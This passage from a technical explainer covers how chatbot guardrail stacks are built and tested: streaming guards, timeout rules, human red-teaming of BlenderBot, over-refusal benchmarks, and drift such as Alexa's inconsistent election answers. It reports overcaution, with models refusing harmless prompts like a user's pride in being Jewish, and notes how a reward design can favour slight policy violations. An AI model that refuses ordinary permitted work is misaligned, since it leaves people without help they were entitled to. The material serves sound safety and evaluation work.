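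Neither arrangement checks the answer. Checking the finished draft gives the guard the most evidence but delays the first words by six seconds. The delay grows with the length of the answer, so it is short for short replies. Showing the draft immediately and checking it afterward avoids the delay but loses most of the protection.

As a compromise, the guard can check the answer while the model writes it, scoring one token as the model produces the next. This adds almost no delay if the guard keeps up. At the load above, HaloGuard can score about 42 tokens a second. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, HaloGuard would be about 1.1 seconds behind by the end of a 300-token answer. Most users wouldn't notice, because they read more slowly than 42 tokens a second.

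### A delay budget for speech

The Thaurus team's limit for questions of fact was 2.5 seconds. With Persona Guardrail's slow-case figure for the answer check, the budget looks like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| First model (average) | 700 ms |
| Second model (upper limit) | 1,500 ms |
| Check of the message, alongside the models | 0 ms |
| Check of the finished answer (99th percentile) | 104 ms |
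| Left for the network and everything else | 196 ms |

If the message check ran before the models, it would take another 104 milliseconds and leave 92. Network delay alone could use up those 92 milliseconds if the answer check ran in the cloud, so the answer check should run close to the models.

The first figure in the time budget is the least reliable because it is an average. If the model it covers takes 1,000 milliseconds and the other model reaches its limit, they use up all 2.5 seconds, and the reply is late however fast the guard is. Setting a time limit on the first model would do more to keep replies on time than making the guard faster.

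A voice assistant can also start speaking before the answer is complete. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say. In that time, the chat model above could write another 300 tokens, and the guard could check them. The user therefore waits only for the first sentence and its check. But the assistant can't take back a spoken sentence, so it must check each one before saying it.

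A text chat has no such fixed limit, but its users care about how soon the first words appear and whether the rest arrives smoothly. In the example, releasing whole sentences delays the first words by 0.4 seconds. After that, the model finishes each new sentence long before the user has read the previous one.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

An ordinary guard can check an answer as it is written if the software repeatedly sends it all the text so far. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests this method with a new check every 32 tokens. For a 320-token answer, the guard makes ten checks and reads 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, 5.5 times the length of the answer. For a 3,200-token answer, it reads 161,600 tokens, about 50 times the length. Qwen3Guard's streaming version keeps its internal state and reads each token once, so its work grows in proportion to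 the answer's length. Its F1 score is only about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete text.

Frequent checks give the guard more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged, 26% of 300-token answers would be flagged at least once. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they applied guards built for complete answers to every sentence in turn. On their own test set, which includes models' written reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of safe answers at some point.

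Smoothing reduces these false alarms. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags an answer only after it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe. Under the same assumption, that would cut the 26% to about 0.03%. The real gain is much smaller because neighboring tokens share nearly all of their context, so a guard that misclassifies one will often misclassify the next.

Averaging over more tokens makes the scores steadier but slower to react. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the text turns harmful, an average over 16 tokens takes eight tokens to reach 0.5. A rule that requires a long run of high scores can also miss short harmful answers. When a user asks whether suicide is the only way out and the bot replies "Yes", there may be only one token to flag.

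Lenin and colleagues therefore have HaloGuard 2.0 flag an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. With scores of 0.20, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81, it flags the answer at the fifth token, whereas a plain threshold of 0.70 would flag it at the second. HaloGuard 2.0 would also flag the one-word answer "Yes" if that scored 0.98. HaloGuard's multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag a one-word answer.

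A guard can also react sooner by predicting where the text is going. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to do this. For each partial answer in the training data, language models wrote 16 possible continuations, another guard scored each one for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. It can therefore flag the opening words of a set of dangerous instructions before the first instruction appears. However, it may also stop a sentence that would have ended harmlessly.

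### How soon streaming guards react

Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers. In nearly 86% of them, the first token that Qwen3Guard flagged was in the marked sentence. Harm was harder to locate when the text included a model's written reasoning, and the guard detected it within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

Kavumba and colleagues compared two guards, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same 813 answers. A flag counts as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence.

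| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

In 91% of these answers, the first sentence is already unsafe. A guard could therefore score well by judging the user's question instead of the answer, a fault that Lenin and colleagues found in their own early model. The test provides little evidence of how well a guard handles answers that begin safely and turn harmful later, which only a check of the answer can catch.

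Lenin and colleagues tested such answers directly, and the results are much worse. In an earlier round of training, a model made the same way as the released one caught 47.6% of the harmful turns. Another version caught 72.6%, but its average F1 on the public tests was nearly five points lower. Lenin and colleagues released the kind that does better on the public tests, but suggest that operators who most want to stop harm early may prefer the other.

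Guards that wait for the end of a sentence have more text to judge. Yu and colleagues' SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five tests, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On one of those tests, WildGuardTest, it caught 89% within two sentences, compared with 53% for the streaming Qwen3Guard, and the two had similar false positive rates. SentGuard's results are probably slightly inflated, because one of the five tests comes from the same collection as its training data.

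Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, report that their monitor processes on average only the first 18% of an answer and is about as accurate as a check of the full text. In a 300-token answer, that is 54 tokens, or about 40 words. A user watching the answer appear could read most of those words before the monitor produces a result.

### Holding text back or taking it away

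A chat system that shows text immediately has to remove it if the guard then flags it, as ChatGPT did when it deleted half-written answers about David Mayer. By then the user may have read the text, copied it or heard it from a screen reader. Removing text also draws attention to it. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to releasing text before it is checked, and their guard checks every token first. Users then never see unchecked text, but they can still be harmed by text that looked harmless when it was checked.

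A buffer lets the guard reassess text before the user sees it. If the chat holds back the latest 40 tokens and the guard fires within 40 tokens of the point where the harm begins, the user sees none of the harmful text. At 50 tokens a second, the text appears 0.8 seconds late, but the answer finishes at almost the usual time because the chat releases the remainder once the model stops. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most serious categories.

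A buffer also lets the system repair an answer. Zhao and colleagues combined their guard and a 40-token buffer with a method that discards the unsafe part and has the model try again, up to five times. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a large language model. Users would have waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. On ordinary traffic, the average wait should be much shorter because few answers need repair.

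The companion bot can switch between these methods from turn to turn. For most conversation, releasing one sentence at a time is enough, and if the guard fires, the answer at least stops at the end of a sentence. After a crisis message, the bot should hold each answer until the guard has checked all of it. A wait of several seconds is unpleasant for someone in distress, so the model should keep these answers short. A 60-token answer is ready to check after 1.6 seconds.

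### When a guard doesn't answer in time

Every time limit needs a rule for checks that exceed it. Suppose 1% of checks time out, regardless of content, and 1% of messages are unwanted. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 will have checks that time out, and 10 of those messages will be unwanted. Blocking all 1,000 stops the 10 unwanted messages but also blocks 990 acceptable ones. This is worthwhile only if letting an unwanted message through is at least 99 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one.

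For the crisis classifier, the invented figures imply about 680 real crises in 100,000 messages, so a message with no score has a 0.68% chance of being one. This is below the 2% needed to justify sending the crisis message, but above the level of about 0.4% at which another check is worthwhile. The bot should therefore rely on a check that can't be late, such as the list of explicit crisis phrases, and examine the answer more strictly.

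Timeouts depend partly on content, because long messages take longer to process. Treating a timeout as a pass is therefore as risky as letting a message through before its pattern match has finished. Under heavy load, it also removes the guard for all users at once, whereas treating timeouts as blocks shuts down the whole service.

A prepared reply is often better than either. For example, "That's taking longer than it should. Could you say it again?" is true, doesn't accuse the user of anything, and lets the guard try again. If slow calls are independent, only one message in 10,000 will time out twice. During an overload, a second timeout is more likely, so after a second failure the bot should say that it is having trouble and suggest trying again later.

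For the companion bot, the rules might be:

| Check that timed out | What the bot does |
|---|---|
| Crisis check of the message | Applies the list of crisis phrases, then holds the model's answer for a full check |
| Other checks of the message | Lets the model answer, provided the answer check is working |
| Check of a finished answer | Sends a prepared reply |
| Check of an answer in progress | Pauses the display, then stops after the last sentence that passed |
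| Checks of both the message and the answer | Sends a prepared reply that includes the crisis line's number |

The last row covers a general failure, when the bot can't tell who needs help. Under the policy's weighting of errors, one unscored message wouldn't justify showing the number. But during an outage the bot can't hold a conversation, so without the number a person in danger would get only an error message.

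## Testing the whole stack and comparing it with safety trained into the model

The rules that rank the layers' flags have to be tested with the layers running together. The crisis phrase list and the insult patterns may each work separately, but if the code ranks their flags in the wrong order, a user in danger whose message triggers both gets a request to be polite.

Estimating the performance of the whole stack from tests of single layers can also give the wrong result. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards separately and calculated from the results that the full set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts. When they ran the full set together, it refused 83% of them.

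### Why people have to judge the replies

Testing a stack requires judging hundreds or thousands of its replies, and the guard's own classifier is a poor judge because it will miss the same harmful replies again. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are harmful, and the guard's classifier catches 70. The same classifier would find nothing harmful in the replies that went out, because the guard has already removed everything it would flag, but a person reading them would find 30 harmful ones. Using a different classifier as the judge only partly solves this, since the result then depends heavily on how similar the two classifiers are.

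In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research raise both objections and conclude that people should judge two-stage models. The study is old, but it compares a model without safeguards, several guards and safety trained into the model on the same conversations, which few later studies do.

### Provoking a chatbot on purpose

Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a set of bots while trying to make them say something offensive. The main bot was BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on Reddit and then on politer conversations written by other crowdworkers. Each conversation had 14 turns. After every bot reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed what share of people would object. Three other workers then checked the labels. The team collected 5,784 conversations containing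 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers caught. New instructions suggesting open questions on sensitive subjects made a large difference. The workers wrote fewer offensive messages but got more offensive replies. They also improved with practice, even within a single conversation. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message, so after ten more messages they were roughly four times as high. Xu and colleagues think the workers were learning that particular bot's weak points.

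The team trained a classifier on these conversations and older collections of offensive text. In the two-stage model, the classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's draft. If it flagged either, the bot suggested changing the subject to one of 1,087 topics, chosen at random.

For the main test, each version of the bot wrote the next reply in 180 held-out conversations, and three people judged each reply. The team counted how often each version changed the subject when people chatted with it normally. It also showed people pairs of conversations and asked which bot they would prefer for a long talk.

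| Version | Acceptable replies when provoked | Subject changes in ordinary chat | Preferred to the bare model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 55.0% | – | – |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Standard classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Standard and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Adversarially trained and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |
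| Safety trained in, no classifier | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |

The bot with just the topic classifier was the only one significantly less popular than the bare model. The adversarially trained classifier removed most offensive replies and hardly ever interrupted an ordinary chat.

The last two columns are noisy, though, because people were having different conversations each time. Adding a second classifier to the topic classifier could never reduce interruptions on the same messages, yet the rate fell from 8.0% to 4.8%.

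The standard classifier and the topic classifier complemented each other unusually well. The model alone gave unacceptable replies in 45% of the conversations. The standard classifier left 28% of those failures, and the topic classifier left 59%. If their misses were independent, both together would leave 17%, and 92.4% of replies would be acceptable. The measured figure was 92.2%, so multiplying the separate results would have given a good estimate here, though it did not for Alotaibi and Ahmed. This is probably because the two classifiers detected different things, since the standard one flagged only about 10% of messages from conversations on sensitive topics.

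A reply counted as "acceptable" if it didn't offend, so a bot that answered every message by changing the subject would score close to 100%. This is why the other two columns matter. Xu and colleagues also didn't study replies to users who mention self-harm. One of their guarded bots responded to a remark about stealing by proposing to talk about Cheetos. That is harmless enough, but the same reply to someone thinking of suicide would be a serious failure, and it might well pass a test for offensive language.

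#### Word lists and trained-in safety in the same study

The team also blocked the model from using listed words as it wrote. In replies to 2,000 Reddit conversations, the share containing a listed word fell from 1.7% to zero, but the share that a safety classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%. The model still wrote offensive sentences with words that weren't on the list.

The version with safety trained in ran without any guard. Xu and colleagues used the standard classifier to find offensive examples in the training data, replaced the target reply in each with a change of subject, and trained BlenderBot further on the result. Automatic flags on the Reddit conversations fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the bot changed the subject in 66% of those conversations. On the provoked conversations, people accepted 75.6% of its replies, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier ran as a separate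 layer.

Another version, which learned the changes of subject from the start of its training, was flagged even less often (0.1%) but did worse with the human judges (68.3%). The two tests used different conversations, so the difference between automatic and human judging doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Still, a team that relied on the automatic figures would have chosen the version that people rated lowest of the three.

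### What 180 conversations can show

A score of 94.4% means 170 acceptable replies out of 180. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.944 × 0.056 / 180), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate for conversations like these is probably between 91% and 98%. The standard classifier's score, 157 out of 180, has a margin of 4.9 points. If the two classifiers were equally good, a gap of 13 replies would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Adding the topic classifier to the better one produced four more acceptable replies, which could easily be due to chance.

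The margin doesn't cover a different kind of user. The crowdworkers in those 180 conversations were provoking earlier bots, so none of them was looking for gaps in the new classifier. The classifier had also been trained on conversations by the same pool of workers. Someone who attacked the finished system directly would probably succeed more often than the score suggests.

Measuring rare failures requires much larger tests. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.05%, a team needs about 6,000 trials without a failure (roughly 3/p), since 0.9995ⁿ must be at most 0.05. If one trial fails, the team needs about 9,500 in all, and if two fail, about 12,600. A guard that meets the target can still fail the test by chance. With a true failure rate of 0.02%, it has only a 30% chance of completing 6,000 trials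 without a failure.

Small counts also make false-alarm rates uncertain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the company's guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.59 points.

### A test plan for the companion bot

The companion bot's team needs people to judge the final reply the user would see, without knowing which version of the stack produced it. The team should also write down its labeling rules before the test, because a rule can change the result more than the guard does. Uber's test set includes messages that combine a permitted request with a forbidden one, and its guard blocked 92.2% of them. Pal and colleagues report a false positive rate for the guard of 3.6% if such messages count as unwanted and 17.1%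 if they count as acceptable.

A random sample of real conversations shows how often the bot interrupts people who have done nothing wrong. A rate per conversation looks much higher than a rate per message. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions. If each session had 20 messages and the triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about one message in 400.

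People should try to provoke unsafe replies from the whole stack, not just the bare model. Testers will find more failures if their instructions suggest sensitive subjects than if they are simply invited to be rude. The most successful testers should return, since practice helps. A fixed set of conversations is still useful for comparing versions, and Xu and colleagues released theirs, along with the classifier and the software for collecting human judgments. But a score on a fixed set becomes less informative once developers have tuned a guard to it.

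Over-refusal means refusing harmless messages that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a piece of software. Public tests include XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench, which collects harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) adds OverBench, with 450,000 prompts generated to suit the weaknesses of particular models. These tests were made for generative models but also work for guards. One guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

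The companion bot's team should add examples from its own subject, such as a user who says the heat is killing them or one who wants to talk about a brother's suicide. The failure rate on such a set will be far higher than on ordinary traffic, so the set is mainly useful for comparing versions.

How well a model avoids giving harmful answers doesn't predict how well it avoids refusing harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two failure rates. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. The two language models that judged the answers agreed well about over-refusal but much less about harm, so a team with few human judges should have them review the harmful cases.

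Some of the companion bot's rules depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, so tests on single messages can't check them. The bot closes the chat at the third clear insult, and after a possible crisis it lowers the threshold for the rest of the conversation. Testers should also try returning to a refused subject after 20 harmless turns. Uber's published results don't cover attacks that develop over several messages, and Pal and colleagues list a guard that reads earlier turns as future work.

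The team repeats the tests with one layer switched off at a time to see what changes. When Xu and colleagues removed the topic classifier from their best version, acceptable replies fell from 96.6% to 94.4%, a difference of four conversations. In ordinary chat, subject changes fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Most operators would probably leave that classifier out.

A similar comparison at Uber shows why the team should convert the results to its own traffic. Uber's guard model works from a list of permitted requests. Adding a list of forbidden ones raised recall from 95.3% to 98.0% but also raised the false positive rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. Accuracy on the test set fell by only one percentage point, because about half of the test messages were unwanted. On a service where 1% of messages are unwanted, adding the forbidden list would catch 27 more of them in every 100,000 messages and block about 4,550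 more acceptable ones, or nearly 170 for each extra unwanted message caught.

Testing a stack by removing one layer at a time can mislead when two layers overlap. If a word list and a classifier catch the same 50 messages, removing either one changes nothing, and a team might wrongly conclude that it can drop both. Layers that seem useless when removed individually should also be tested with both switched off.

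### Silent running on live traffic

A guard in silent running scores real messages without acting on them, as in the detect mode of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. This exposes unusual cases that nobody thought to test. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent monitor with a rule against repeated filler text. On the first day of silent running, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. With enforcement on, the same false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers narrowed the rule on that first day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without a flag.

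After twenty-six days without a flag, the monitor could still misfire on one day in nine, by the formula above. Those days also gave no evidence that it would catch a real fault in live use, because it flagged nothing.

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's final system also comes from silent running. It includes all flagged messages, some of which may have been real attacks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also doesn't measure missed attacks.

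A team that already has a guard can run the new version without acting on its verdicts and compare them with the old version's actions. Disagreements show which interactions to examine, but not which version is right. At Uber, a stronger model therefore judges sampled interactions without seeing the guard's verdict. The cases where the model and the guard disagree then go to independent review, along with a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

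Silent running can't show how users respond to being blocked, when they may rephrase, give up or become angry. Uber therefore follows it with a limited rollout that enforces the new policy before making it fully active. For the companion bot's crisis check, silent running is also risky, because the bot might ignore a person whom the new classifier has correctly identified as in crisis. The old check should stay in force throughout, and it would be sensible to show the crisis message for at least the clearest new flags from the first day.

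### Separate guards and trained-in safety

Developers can also make a chatbot safer by training the generative model to refuse or answer carefully. Most large operators use both this training and separate guards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trains its models to respond safely and adds layers that check inputs and outputs. The dispute is over whether to rely more on the training or on the added layers.

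| | Separate guard | Safety trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Developers can change it without touching the model | Developers must retrain and retest the model |
| Removal by users | Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the guard out | Harder to remove, though further training can weaken it |
| Running cost | Extra computing for every message it checks | None beyond the model's own |
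| Fluency | A prepared reply may not fit the conversation | The model can fit its answer to what the user said |

The main argument for separate guards is that developers can update them quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the security company Sangfor had to adapt its guard to 15 new threats between April and June 2026 and succeeded with 14. Its staff had previously managed at most three or four a month, or nine to twelve a quarter, so the increase is modest. These figures are Sangfor's own. The company says its pace now depends more on how often new threats appear than on how fast its engineers work.

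Some separate guards are hard to update, since an ordinary classifier usually needs retraining when its policy changes. Developers can update OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard just by editing its written policy. But according to TechInformed's summary of OpenAI's technical report, classifiers trained on many labeled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

A separate guard also lets a company offer the same model with different restrictions for different users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model, as Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. If all the safety had been trained into the model, the company would have needed two versions of it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously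 and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Xu and colleagues point out that a model with a separate guard is harder to share and needs more computing power than a model alone, and that users of an open model can skip the guard. They also argue that a conversational agent should, in the long run, understand for itself that what it is saying is unsafe. However, models with trained-in safety can become less safe when developers train them further for other tasks, a problem that *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) examines.

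Extra computing is now a weaker argument against separate guards. As *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) points out, safety trained into the model adds no computing to each answer, whereas Anthropic's first guard added 23.7%. Anthropic's latest system uses only 3.5% as much computing as the older design that Cunningham and colleagues compared it with. If that older design used about as much as the first guard, the latest one adds less than 1% to the model's computing.

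It is less clear which approach is harder to defeat. *MMAligner* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, claims that safety training is typically more robust because it is part of the model. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and found the opposite, with the same classifier doing better as a separate layer by 21 conversations out of 180. The difference is more than chance, but it comes from one early training method that taught a small model to change the subject, and current methods are much better.

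Trained-in safety also causes false alarms, and developers can't correct them by moving a threshold. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, apparently because the message named a religious group. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that Deep Alignment, a method for making trained-in refusals more robust, often led models to reject more than 10% of harmless queries. That paper proposes a rival method, whose developers had a reason to find fault with Deep Alignment.

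Combining the two approaches may work better than using either alone. The fine-tuning study developed PING, a safety measure for the model itself, and compared it with two separate guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on code-writing tasks. PING alone did better than the guards for every model but one, and PING with a guard did better still.

### OpenAI's safe completions

Prepared replies and trained-in refusals can both sound abrupt. In August 2025, OpenAI published a training method meant to replace many flat refusals with partial answers. The older method taught a model to judge the user's intent, then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the older method's response depended on wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused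 when the user asked for the same facts in slightly more suspicious words.

Safe completion judges the answer instead of the intent. During training, one score rates how safe an answer is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative. Here are some invented scores:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
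|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General answer without the details | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Full answer that slightly breaks the policy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. If the penalty for a slight violation is too small, a response that breaks the policy slightly scores higher than one that follows it.

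Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in this part of their training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. A language model with access to OpenAI's policy graded the safety of these answers, which again raises the problem of a judge that resembles the training signal.

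The team therefore had people who had not seen the policy compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. The gain in helpfulness is well supported, but the gain in safety is small.

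GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, showed a larger improvement over o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them had the potential for moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These experiments compare two kinds of trained-in safety, so they can't show that a separate guard is unnecessary. People still judged one answer in ten unsafe. But a guard that checks drafts would have fewer to replace, so users would see fewer prepared replies. When GPT-5 got the fireworks question, it also told the user what it was leaving out, which avoids the complaint that soft refusals hide the fact that the model is refusing. Later work tries to make clear refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse in place but steers the wording toward explanations and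 constructive alternatives.

### Whether guards drive users away

In Xu and colleagues' study, crowdworkers said which bot they would prefer to talk to. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, looked at whether real users came back. They worked at Chai Research, which runs a chatbot platform, and assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of a bot. The changes in 30-day retention are relative to the first version:

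| Version | Safety score | Users returning after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Then tuned on safer books | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then tuned on users' edits, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Tuned on safer books and all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a layer that rejects unsafe user messages | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Chai lets users rewrite the bot's replies, and these edits served as training data. The version trained on all of them was the least safe of the five, yet it kept about 6% more users than the one trained only on safe edits. Adding the moderation layer kept another 5%. Lu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of safety improves the user's experience. But users may have liked bots that had learned from other users' edits, and a separate moderation layer did not make those bots less appealing. This explanation fits the figures at least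 as well.

The paper doesn't give group sizes or margins of error. If 10% of users normally returned, a team would need about 50,000 new users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one the moderation layer made. The safety scores are also uncertain because they come entirely from toxic-bert, the classifier that overrates the toxicity of African American English.

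All the researchers worked for Chai, which profits when users return and would like to show that its moderation doesn't put them off. Retention is also a doubtful measure of a companion bot's value. A lonely user may come back every day because the bot is good company or because it has encouraged them to depend on it, and retention doesn't distinguish between the two.

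## Keeping the stack correct over time

A test shows how a stack performs on the day of the test. The stack gets worse afterward even if the team leaves every rule and threshold alone, because users' language, the news and the software around the guard keep changing.

| What changes | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Users write "unalive" when they mean suicide | The crisis list matches fewer messages |
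| News | A film called *Suicide Squad* comes out | One rule's matches jump within a day |
| The rule list | An old rule redirects all talk of elections, and a new one answers questions about polling places | Similar questions get different replies |
| Facts in prepared replies | A helpline changes its number | A user complains, or nobody notices |
| The generative model | A new version stops apologizing when it refuses | The count of refusals drops overnight |
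| Outside services | A supplier closes its toxicity classifier | Calls to it fail |

A rule that has stopped matching is harder to notice than one that misfires, since few users complain about a missing flag. Counting each rule's matches every week helps the team notice. If a rule usually matches 40 messages a week, chance typically moves the count by about six (the square root of 40), so 45 is normal, but 15 or 70 is worth investigating. The team should divide the count by total traffic first, or a busy week will look like a change in users' language.

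The counts can also become inaccurate when models change their wording. As OpenAI and Anthropic models stopped apologizing, a team that counted refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would have seen its count fall almost to zero, even though the models were still refusing requests.

A model's answers about a subject can also shift with the news. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as a candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". The researchers don't claim that the news caused this, but an answer check tuned on drafts from June would have been applied to different drafts in August.

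### Alexa and the missing candidate

On September 3, 2024, a video on X showed a woman asking Amazon's Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa said it couldn't promote a candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa praised Harris's track record and commitment to progressive ideals.

The answer about Trump was a prepared reply. Amazon's staff had written such replies, which they call manual overrides, for Trump and Biden but not for Harris, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. That account comes from an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. Between July 21, when Harris entered the race, and September 2, Alexa got only 225 requests for reasons to vote for her, compared with 14,000 for Trump.

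The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) uses internal documents to trace the problem to Info LLM, a component that Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. The two accounts are consistent, since without an override the question about Harris presumably went to the new component. Info LLM had at first reduced Alexa's errors on political questions, so Amazon would have seen no reason to worry in the average error rates.

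For most subjects, it is sensible to write replies for the most common questions first. Here the harm came from the contrast between two answers, and somebody filmed it even though only five questions a day were about Harris. Reviewing a random sample of 100 such requests might not have helped either, because there was a one-in-five chance that none would concern Harris.

The team would have found the gap with a substitution test, which means asking the same question with each candidate's name in turn and checking that the replies match. A single rule that uses a shared list of candidates is better still, because any candidate added to the list gets the same reply as the others.

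Fox Business reports that Amazon learned of the video within an hour and had an override for Harris in place within two. Amazon later audited the system and added overrides for all candidates. But questions varied in their wording as well as in the candidate they named. Workers also had to block an answer to "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?" that listed people's concerns about his policies. In the process, one of them found an error that Info LLM had not caused. Alexa still named Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate, although he had dropped out in August.

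Stale facts remain a problem even if a newer generative model answers such questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a 2026 Forum AI study, nearly 36% of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error.

### When a supplier closes

Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that failed to flag DiaSafety's examples, will end service on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another. It handled requests for higher quotas only until February 2026, so a team that wants to score a large archive before the shutdown must do so within its existing quota.

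The closure is most dangerous in a stack that treats a failed call as a pass, because on January 1 the stack would keep answering normally with one layer missing. An alarm on failed calls would reveal this within minutes.

A new classifier needs a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. Suppose the old threshold flagged 20 messages in 1,000. The team can score the same stored messages with both classifiers and start from the new threshold that also flags 20. This keeps the workload the same, though the new classifier may flag different messages. If both classifiers flag the same 12 messages, each also flags eight that the other passes, and people should label those 16 to see which classifier is right more often. The team can run this comparison on live traffic only while the old service is still running.

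A downloaded open-weight model can't be shut down in this way, though its developers may stop updating it. Human labels are the most durable part of the layer because a team can use them to calibrate any later classifier.

### How rules multiply

Any two rules can conflict if one message matches both. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many rules make about a hundred times as many pairs. In the table, each pair takes a minute to check, which means writing a message that matches both rules and deciding on the right reply.

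| Rules per language | Pairs in one language | Time to check them | Ten languages, kept apart | Ten languages, all rules on every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
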